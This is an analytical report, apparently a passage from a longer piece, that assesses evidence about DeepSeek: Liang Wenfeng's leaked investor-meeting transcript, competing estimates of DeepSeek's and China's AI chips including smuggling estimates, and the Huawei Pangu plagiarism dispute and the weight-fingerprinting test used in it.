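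There are good reasons to think the transcript records a real meeting. It contains the lines in Liu's account, including one that a company wanting 5 percent of GDP from AI loses to one wanting 1 percent, which loses to one wanting 0.1 percent. Liu also described an investor whose questions were so long that Liang forgot one, and the transcript contains a similar exchange. In it, Liang says DeepSeek's last release came at the end of April, which fits the V4 preview of 24 April and the meeting date of 20 May given in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. According to Fan and Li's sources, DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments.

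None of this proves the transcript is genuine. Liu's article was public, so a forger could have copied the best lines from it, and Liang could have been just as angry about a fake. The two accounts also differ slightly. Liu says the meeting was held on Tencent's conferencing software, while the host in the transcript mentions a Zoom chat window.

The wording is less reliable than the document as a whole, because the text appears to have been produced by speech-recognition software. One investor addresses Liang as "Brother Yang", and a model that DeepSeek hopes to match appears as "Office", probably a mishearing of Anthropic's Opus. Liang was also imprecise with numbers. In a single answer he gave four different estimates of how far China is behind the United States, first 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally two years, which he called the simple version.

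Some outlets dropped the doubts within days. On 1 August, *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) presented the leaked words as Liang's own statement, a week after Fortune had run the Bloomberg story with its warning. The headline includes the quotation "No one manages them", but in the transcript those words describe only the time researchers spend on their own ideas. Liang says the rest of their time, ideally no more than half, goes to work the company organises from the top, such as preparing V4 for release.

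### What Liang told investors

Much of what Liang Wenfeng said at the leaked 2026 investor meeting would have been familiar to readers of his interviews with Waves. He repeated his 2023 statement that his companies had no performance targets, and his 2024 statements that DeepSeek worked from the bottom up, wasn't out to grab users and wanted AGI.

Liang has given different accounts of whether Chinese innovators lack money. In 2024 he said that they had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. In 2026 he told investors that the only real difference between China and the United States was resources, meaning chips and the capital to buy them. He may have learned this from trying to train bigger models, but he also had a reason to say it to these investors, because he was raising money from them.

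His description of DeepSeek's prices changed too. In 2024 he said they left a little profit above cost. In 2026 he said DeepSeek set them so that a server paid for itself in ten months, and called this a sixfold profit, which is correct if a server lasts sixty months. An investor wrote in the chat that this was too much, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recalls that DeepSeek had already published a similar figure in February 2025, when it calculated the profit on R1's paid service at 545 percent of cost.

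The most substantial new material was Liang's route to AGI, which he described as a staircase. In 2025 models learned to reason in writing before they answered, and in 2026 they learned to work as agents that carry out tasks. The next step is continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its training ends. Liang gave the example of a new employee who, after two months, hears "get Xiao Wang" and knows who that is and where to find him, while a current model needs this spelled out every time. He said nobody had yet found a method for continual learning that worked well.

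He thought a model that could learn this way could develop its own successor and would then make robots much easier to build. He expected the change to be gradual but to speed up as AI helped with AI research. DeepSeek's next model was therefore supposed to be useful first of all to DeepSeek.

ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI did not come up in the four-hour meeting, and the transcript confirms this. Liang talks about machines that improve themselves without mentioning how people would keep control of them, and no investor asks. This is some evidence of what the people in the meeting thought was worth discussing. It is weaker evidence of Liang's private views, because a founder has little reason to raise disasters with his shareholders unprompted. Still, he had time to talk at length about goodwill towards the world and restraint, by which he meant taking a smaller share of the profits.

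An investor asked Liang whether Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly, could be a model for DeepSeek. Liang answered that DeepSeek was a company and had to survive, and that the government wouldn't give him a cent (政府不会给我一分钱). ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Communist Party has so much power over a small lab, and suggests that Liang wanted to assure investors that he would look after the finances. The warning is sensible, but ChinaTalk also reports him as saying that the government would give nothing "should the company fail", a condition that isn't in the transcript. Taken literally, the remark also seems inconsistent with the funding round, in which a national AI fund invested 980 million yuan, according to Liu. Liang could reply that the fund was buying shares and not giving him anything.

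### Why a private pitch is not simply more honest

Liang had an audience at the leaked May meeting, as he did in his interviews, and he wanted patient money from the investors and a promise not to hire away his staff, which Liu calls his most important requirement. He also had reason to expect that his words would spread, because two people from every institution were on the call and the host pleaded for secrecy. People tend to trust a leak more than an interview because the speaker did not expect them to hear it, but that reason is weaker here.

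Most of the investors had already been chosen, so Liang had less need to sell the company than in a first meeting. But talks on the next round began within weeks of the first round closing.

Readers can best judge each of Liang's claims by asking whether it helped him with the investors at the meeting. He told them that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI as long as the team stayed together, and that in the worst case selling access to its existing models could support a listed company. Investors like to hear both, so neither is strong evidence. He also admitted that DeepSeek had no working method for continual learning, that its consumer users were for the moment a pure cost, and that about half of its core researchers were labelling data. These admissions did little to help his pitch, so they deserve more weight. The same goes for a remark about buying hardware that does not comply with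 the rules, which is discussed later with the chip estimates.

The public interview with Waves gave Liang a chance to recruit young researchers, and he used it to praise curiosity and to say that top talent wants the hardest problems. He was guarded both there and in the investor meeting, but outsiders can compare what he said in each. A claim he made to both recruits and investors is less likely to have been invented for either audience.

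### What DeepSeek did

Liang's statements are more useful as evidence when they can be compared with what DeepSeek did. The comparison requires checking his original wording, including its hedges, and asking what DeepSeek would have done differently if he hadn't meant it.

| What Liang said in 2023 and 2024 | What DeepSeek did by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is AGI | Put research ahead of sales and stayed out of profitable side fields | Consistent, but hard to prove |
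| We will not go closed-source | Released its main models openly, including V4-Flash in July 2026 | Kept so far |
| No plans to raise money in the short term | Closed its first outside round 23 months later and raised a second in autumn 2026 | Kept as worded |
| No need to build applications ourselves, though we could | Ran a free chat assistant from January 2025 but made little effort to profit from it | Mostly kept |

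AGI is the hardest of the four to test, because almost anything an AI company does could count as a step towards it. Revenue gives a hint. DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information's *Deepseek*. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but only about 1 percent of the sum it had just raised. Such low revenue could mean that the company puts research first, or that it is bad at selling.

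The projects DeepSeek turns down are more informative. Liang told investors that video generation was a good business but had nothing to do with the main line of intelligence, so DeepSeek would not enter it. If DeepSeek does release a video generator, it will be because Liang changed his mind or needed the money.

DeepSeek has a strong record on openness. ChinaTalk notes that it has released all its models since R1 under a permissive licence that lets companies run them without paying. But Liang's promise allowed some flexibility from the start. He said in 2024 that it was more important to build a strong technical ecosystem first, and "first" (先) leaves room for a later stage. The China Academy omitted the word. In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably (可能) be open too. He added that openness did no harm to a business content with a sixfold profit, but would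 hinder one seeking a hundredfold profit.

Openness also attracts staff, and Liang argued that it makes commercial success more likely, so outsiders can't tell from DeepSeek's releases whether it is motivated by idealism or calculation. A harder test would be whether DeepSeek would still release a model that was well ahead of every open competitor if it could charge a great deal for access by keeping it closed.

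Outsiders went furthest wrong on Liang's position on funding. He said in 2023 that he was already talking to possible funders, and that venture capitalists were reluctant because they wanted quick commercial returns, so he had never rejected outside money on principle. ChinaTalk's introduction shortened his "no financing plans in the short term" to "no plans to fundraise", although the translation below it was correct. By July 2026, the Chinese article that Sinocism translated presented his statement as a principle that DeepSeek had since broken.

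In early 2025, GZERO Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Liang was turning investors away and worried that their money could change DeepSeek's open approach. He turned down Tencent, among others, but a little over a year later it invested about 10 billion yuan on his terms. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, reports that the money went through a partnership that Liang manages and that most investors cannot sell for five years. Liang told investors that the round had also eased his biggest worry, losing staff, because employees now held valuable share options.

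The leak delayed the second funding round but did not stop it. According to Fan and Li, DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan in July. The round went through in the autumn, with a reported total of more than ten times that amount.

Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had also begun to prepare a share listing and might file in 2026, though ChinaTalk wrote in August that Liang had reportedly pushed the plans back. Liang told the investors that the founders had not set out to list the company, but when one investor assumed it would list, he said he could satisfy both public shareholders and researchers. A listing would not break any promise he made to Waves. It would give him shareholders who can sell at any time and give outsiders regular financial accounts.

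Liang had told Waves that nothing prevented DeepSeek from making applications if it needed to, so the chat assistant that became famous in January 2025 was consistent with that position. He told investors that at one point DeepSeek did not want to keep serving the assistant's users, but they wouldn't leave. He was more interested in business customers, and thought annualized sales to them could reach several hundred million dollars if demand grew and he could buy more chips. The revenue reported through July works out at about $120 million a year.

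Some of the other claims in the transcript can now be checked. Liang guessed the next release would arrive at the end of June, and the official V4-Flash appeared on 31 July. He said training of a much larger model, with perhaps 150 billion active parameters, might start at the end of 2026 at the earliest. He also said fewer people left DeepSeek than left its competitors. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* names four core members who left in 2025 and early 2026, including a main author of R1. That source is thin, and even a reliable list of departures could not test his claim without the same list for the competitors.

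### Tang Jie and a claim with a clearer test

Statements by Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, are easier to check than Liang's because Tang speaks in public more often and his company is listed in Hong Kong. At a panel translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that Zhipu had "open-sourced a lot", which anyone can check by looking up the GLM models on Hugging Face. Liang's promise not to go closed-source is about the future, so outsiders can only check whether he has kept it so far.

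Tang's defence of Zhipu's reliance on post-training is a better comparison, because he too was explaining his company's intentions to investors. If Zhipu relied on post-training by choice, it should be able to train a new and larger base model when it decides to. The larger model expected in December 2026 would dispel the doubts if it turned out to be strong. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of compute could also explain it.

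## Estimating how many chips DeepSeek and China have

Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie both told investors that their companies were short of chips. Outsiders can't easily check this, because DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips. Estimates of its total range from about two thousand to fifty thousand, partly because people count different things.

### The claims about DeepSeek

The oldest figure is 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's best AI chip before the H100. Liang gave it in his 2023 interview with Waves. Patel and colleagues date the purchase to 2021, before any export restrictions. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan on two data centres. The purchase was legal, so High-Flyer had no reason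 to hide it.

In December 2024 DeepSeek gave the second figure, the 2,048 H800s on which it had trained V3.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s and that it couldn't discuss them because of the export controls. He gave no source, and his company's customers included DeepSeek's American competitors.

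Patel and colleagues published a more detailed estimate a week later. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. They counted about 10,000 each of H800s and H100s, plus orders for many more H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the rules tightened in 2023. Subtracting the H800s and H100s from the total leaves about 30,000 H20s.

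In December 2025 The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Smugglers had reportedly installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to leave, and then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and thought it far-fetched, but would pursue any tip. It did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips, and it has an interest in appearing to control where its products go. In February 2026 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the US government knew.

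Liang's own figures come from the unconfirmed transcript of his May 2026 investor meeting. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that institutions that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript's contents. In it, Liang puts DeepSeek's compute at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", a figure that also appears in 凤凰网科技's digest, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He also says that Huawei has allocated DeepSeek roughly 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which he equates to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. He told the investors that DeepSeek was buying every chip it could get at a reasonable price, and that its purchasing department would have done superbly if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, another edited version of the transcript.

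Liang also referred to buying noncompliant chips, which makes it more likely that DeepSeek has some restricted hardware. His remark doesn't confirm the reports about Blackwells, since several kinds of Nvidia chip are noncompliant in China.

The newest claim is that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) takes this from a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed people. DeepSeek would use the chips for inference, or running finished models for users. The order could take more than a year to fill because a shortage of memory and other parts limits Huawei to hundreds of thousands of these chips in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

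### Which claims conflict

The claims are easier to compare in H100-equivalents. The table's conversion rates for Nvidia chips come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts an A100 as about 0.32 of an H100, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200, a common Blackwell chip, as 2.5. The table counts four or five Ascend 950s as one Blackwell, an assumption in line with Liang's ratio and Cunningham's estimates.

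| Claim | H100-equivalents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 3,200 | High-Flyer's stock in 2021 and 2022 |
| 2,048 H800s | 2,048 | The cluster for one training run |
| 50,000 H100s (Wang) | 50,000 | Everything DeepSeek has |
| 50,000 Hoppers (Patel and colleagues) | About 24,500, if 30,000 are H20s | Chips shared with High-Flyer, some still on order |
| Several thousand Blackwells | 5,000 to 12,500, for 2,000 to 5,000 chips | Smuggled chips only |
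| 20,000 H-equivalents (Liang) | 20,000 | DeepSeek's compute in May 2026 |
| 16,000 Ascend 950s (Liang) | 8,000 to 10,000 | An allocation from Huawei |
| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 80,000 to 100,000 | A plan |

The V3 paper counts only the chips used for one run, so it doesn't conflict with the other estimates. Wang's estimate does conflict with the one from Patel and colleagues, although both put the total at 50,000 chips. Wang's chips are all H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, while only a fifth of the chips in the other estimate are H100s. Wang's estimate also implies twice as much compute.

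Liang's total is harder to reconcile with the rest. If DeepSeek had kept everything Patel and colleagues listed, received its Huawei chips and also obtained a few thousand Blackwells, it would have had about 38,000 to 47,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026, roughly double the total he gave. Some of the older chips may belong to High-Flyer's traders. Some H20 orders may have fallen through when the US began requiring licences for them in April 2025, and the Huawei chips may not all have arrived. The reports about Blackwells may also be wrong. Liang may have left out hardware he didn't want to discuss, or played down the total to raise more money.

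Outsiders should not count The Information's six sources and the US official as seven independent witnesses. The official may have had separate intelligence, but may instead have relied on the same people or partly on the published story.

The reports about Huawei chips also seem to disagree. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who say Liang told investors that training more on domestic chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. Yet according to the Bloomberg report, DeepSeek has no current plans to train on the 950DT, which Huawei designed with training in mind. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or Liang may have meant another product. Both reports concern DeepSeek's plans, so they aren't evidence of how many chips it already has.

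### How outsiders count chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a lab used from the size and length of a training run. They divide the estimated total number of operations by the number a single chip completes in a day in practice, then divide the resulting chip-days by the length of the run in days. Cunningham used this method to check Meituan's claim that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat activates about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan had disclosed that its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggested they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak and lost some time to failures. He calculated that the run would take 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000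 chips, which makes Meituan's claim plausible.

The method works less well when the developer discloses neither the number of chips nor the duration. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days or 81,000 for 30 days. The size of that run is also a guess, because Moonshot hasn't published its token count and Cunningham used LongCat's instead. The method usually underestimates a company's total chips, because the final run may take a fifth or less of the computation that goes into developing a model.

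A variant starts from the demand for a lab's finished models. From DeepSeek's revenue and prices, Cunningham estimates that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Running mostly the small V4-Flash, 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei chips in the transcript could therefore handle this demand, but the estimate doesn't show whether DeepSeek uses them for it.

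Analysts can also estimate chip numbers from sellers' financial accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's legal imports of H20s at almost $18 billion. That would buy 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each, or 1.8 million at $10,000. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352 is close to the first estimate but far more precise than the method allows. Errors in price are fairly small for Nvidia, a public company that reports its sales. They matter more for Chinese makers, and analysts must also guess how well those makers' chips perform. Sales figures seldom identify the final user, and they include chips that have since failed.

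Comparing trade records can reveal shipments that sellers don't report. When one country exports servers to another, both customs services should record the shipment, and a large mismatch suggests that somebody has hidden its destination. But traders also misclassify goods, and the two countries may value them differently or record a different country of origin. Even accurate records may not show where hardware ends up. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent in a year, and Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the hardware on to China, though it could have been doing both.

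Satellites can find the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Analysts treat one of its buildings as operational because the structure is complete and the images show some cooling fans turning. They estimate the site's power at 170 megawatts, based on its cooling equipment. They then convert this to 81,000 H100-equivalents, using the type of chip that is probably inside and the power each one needs. Getting the chip type wrong changes the result a great deal. Cunningham estimates that the older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT.

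Satellite counts tend to be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the total for verified Chinese clusters as a lower bound because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Satellite images also don't show who uses the chips. The Horinger site belongs to Huawei, but DeepSeek is reportedly building in the same region, so an analyst could easily credit one company with the other's hardware.

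Chips rented abroad are even harder to count. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The chips did not cross the Chinese border, so they would not appear in customs data. ChinaTalk's analyst added up known overseas projects, including a ByteDance cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. He asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him. The multiplier is a guess, so his total could be too high or too low.

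Finally, most of the claims about DeepSeek come from insiders. They can know things that aren't in any public record, such as which chips a lab keeps for its best model. But listeners often can't tell whether an insider has seen the chips or only heard about them, and people who repeat a claim can change "Hopper" to "H100" or report an order as a delivery.

### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the compute in the country. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It combined the results of two estimation methods to get these numbers.

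The estimate of diverted chips starts with those that allegedly left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lists twelve cases from indictments and news reports, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. In the indictment, they specifically identify only $510 million worth as having reached China, though they also allege that most of the servers went there. In the other case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled.

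Epoch AI estimates the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the final range. For Supermicro, the simulation picks a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers, and for Megaspeed between zero and 50,000 chips. It then discounts everything by about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors detect.

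A rough hand calculation uses the middle of each range. Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other ten cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. The discount reduces this to about 153,000. Dividing by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent gives roughly 610,000, not far from the full simulation's 530,000.

The detection rate affects the estimate most. At a rate of 10 percent, the same 153,000 chips imply a total of 1.5 million, and at 80 percent they imply 190,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI looked at rates for other crimes, including tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent, which would raise the low end of the estimate.

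The resale estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors, 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, by the number of chips each sells in a year, mostly between 204 and 12,000. It allows for larger dealers during the months in 2025 when the US government blocked sales of the H20. It then raises the total to account for the smuggled chips that bypass these vendors, which it thinks are about 18 percent of all smuggled chips. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

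Most of the vendor assumptions come from CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. It found 132 listings for restricted chips across three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but the authors called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and two dealers can offer the same ones.

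Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate when it combines the two, but the combined median is closer to the resale figure. This is because Epoch AI averages random draws from two lopsided distributions, and occasional very high draws pull up the result. Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are independent. They may not be, because Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, and each estimate depends on what reporters happened to find. The true range of uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published one.

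In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* added evidence from trade records. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to compute, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more credible, because the records don't depend on a leak or an indictment. But the 180,000 can't simply be added to the 660,000, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and the gap may include chips that Epoch AI had already counted. The gap also covers only one route, and it is consistent with a total near the bottom of Epoch AI's range or a much higher one.

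Official documents also cover only part of the smuggling trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers divert.

### ChinaTalk's national count

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese companies can use, by adding up four channels.

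| Channel | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third lower than Epoch AI's, mostly because of the type of chip. The two are closer in number of chips, about 378,000 against 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Both estimates build on the CNAS study, so neither independently confirms the other. A single event can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case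 became public.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked from the demand side, estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared results only after they had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could easily be luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right within a factor of ten.

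Some estimates of China's total appear to disagree because they count chips from different channels. ChinaTalk gives China about an eighth of the world's compute, while Epoch AI's import data put its share since 2022 at about 10 percent. ChinaTalk's figure includes rented chips. Without them, its total for China falls to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the 20 million it uses as the world total. Epoch AI's statement that a third of China's compute was smuggled likewise refers only to chips inside China. Smuggled chips would be closer to a fifth of all the compute Chinese companies can use.

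Converting a total for computing power into a number of chips also requires knowing the numerical precision behind the total. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 has a peak of about one petaflop at 16-bit precision and two at 8-bit. The figure could therefore be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s or about 800,000, depending on which precision the officials used.

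### Owned, rented and usable chips

Chips that a company owns and keeps in China are the hardest for the US government to take away. A rental provider or a new US rule can cut off access to rented chips, although US rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026. Including rented chips in the national total makes sense for measuring what Chinese labs can do this year, but it is misleading for estimating what they could do if relations with the US got worse.

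ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is not a strong objection, because the fast links a training run needs are between the chips. These can all be in one building in Malaysia while the engineers work from Beijing or fly in, as those with the hard drives did. Chinese limits on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle, as the same reader argued.

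A company can't always use all its chips for a given task. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware, so a large cluster of it may be hard to keep running. Peak computing power also doesn't account for memory, which matters more for inference. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by that measure, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for serving users. A total in H100-equivalents also overstates how much training China can do on Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's best Blackwells has about five times the peak computing power of an Ascend 950DT but gets eight to ten times as much done in large training runs.

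China also cannot pool its chips. Cunningham notes that processors from different makers use different software and networking, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several brands. When Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910s in 2025, Epoch AI argued that China's supply of domestic chips was too scattered among developers, and too prone to defects, to train models at the largest scale. One company has since assembled 50,000 domestic chips for LongCat, though that model is well behind the best.

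A national total is a poor guide to how many chips DeepSeek has. If Liang's figure of 20,000 is right, his company has less than 1 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, and China could double its stock without DeepSeek getting any more chips. Liang also told investors that "we" use a twentieth as much compute as the United States. By Epoch AI's import data, the United States has about seven times as much as China, so he was probably comparing individual labs or models.

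The Chinese site 虎嗅 (2026) confused DeepSeek's compute with China's when it published a copy of the leaked transcript. The page's summary gives DeepSeek about 20,000 H-equivalents, but its description for search engines gives that number for the whole of China (中国仅两万张H等效算力). A reader who trusted the description would underestimate the country's compute by a factor of about 140.

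## The Huawei Pangu dispute and Chinese tech media as sources

Huawei trains its own language models, called Pangu, partly to show what its Ascend chips can do. On 30 June 2025 it openly released three AI products, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. One was Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within a week, a little-known group accused Huawei of building it from an Alibaba model, Huawei denied this, and someone claiming to work in the company's lab published an essay backing the accusation.

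### The accusation, the denial and the essay

On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper in English on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Upcycling means copying the weights of an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and then continuing to train it. Alibaba has upcycled its own models, and its licence for Qwen 2.5 14B lets others build on the model if they keep the licence notices. The complaint was that Huawei had hidden what it did.

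Whether Huawei trained Pangu from scratch or started from Qwen matters to anyone judging its Ascend chips. Only a good model trained from scratch would show that the chips can handle the whole training process, rather than just the later part.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a Reuters story in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab also said some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. The paper had compared weights, not code, so only the denial of incremental training addressed its claim. The lab offered no evidence for that denial, though it could have published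 training logs or early checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The essay, titled *盘古之殇* (roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu"), was online by the afternoon of 6 July, when a user of a Chinese web-hosting forum reposted it with a link to a GitHub account named "hw-whistleblower". The writer claimed to work on the Pangu team and alleged that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as Huawei's.

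English summaries were soon imprecise about the details. In *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, zhangxinyue (2025) wrote that Huawei was accused of repackaging Qwen's "code and architecture", although the paper's main evidence was the weights. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which summarises Chinese technology news for English readers, attributed the claim to "a former employee" in a one-sentence entry in *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). The essay's writer claims at the start to be an employee, and nobody had publicly confirmed either description.

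### How the test works

Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Each layer has four main attention matrices: query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. This gives four curves per model, one for each type of matrix, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last.

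They then rescaled each curve to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means the curves have the same shape. If one model's values over three layers were 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 and another's were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, the correlation would be 1, even though the second model's values are twice as large. When two models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to match the longer one.

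For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention.

The paper checked the method on models with known parents. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, fine-tuned from a Llama model, had almost the same curves as that model. A mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model also had almost the same curves as its parent. Alibaba's model is the closest parallel to what the paper accused Huawei of doing.

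We would therefore expect a high correlation if Huawei had started from Qwen's weights. The calculation is symmetrical, so it can't show which model came first, but Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. The paper also says that the model's core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but comparing weights can't show what they knew.

### Objections to the test

The weakest part of the paper is its set of comparison models. Unrelated models score well above zero because their curves partly reflect the models' design and how developers usually train them. Two labs that chose the same layer count and dimensions and followed similar recipes might therefore get similar curves without copying. To rule this out, the paper needed an independently trained model with the same shape as Qwen 2.5 14B, and none of the twelve was one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a later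 tool for tracing models' parentage, deliberately includes such a case with OpenLLaMA, which has Llama's dimensions but was trained independently.

The 0.927 correlation is also closer to those of other pairs than the headline suggests. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to natural variation among models from the same company. They set no threshold in advance for what would count as copying.

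Tests of this general kind can flag unrelated models as copies. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests several published methods on models with known histories. One method, which compares models' outputs, gave Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B a similarity of 0.9967 out of 1. The paper also explains how a copier could fool tests that look at single attention matrices. For example, multiplying a layer's query matrix by two and halving its key matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but alters both curves. This would hide a copy, so it can't explain away a high score.

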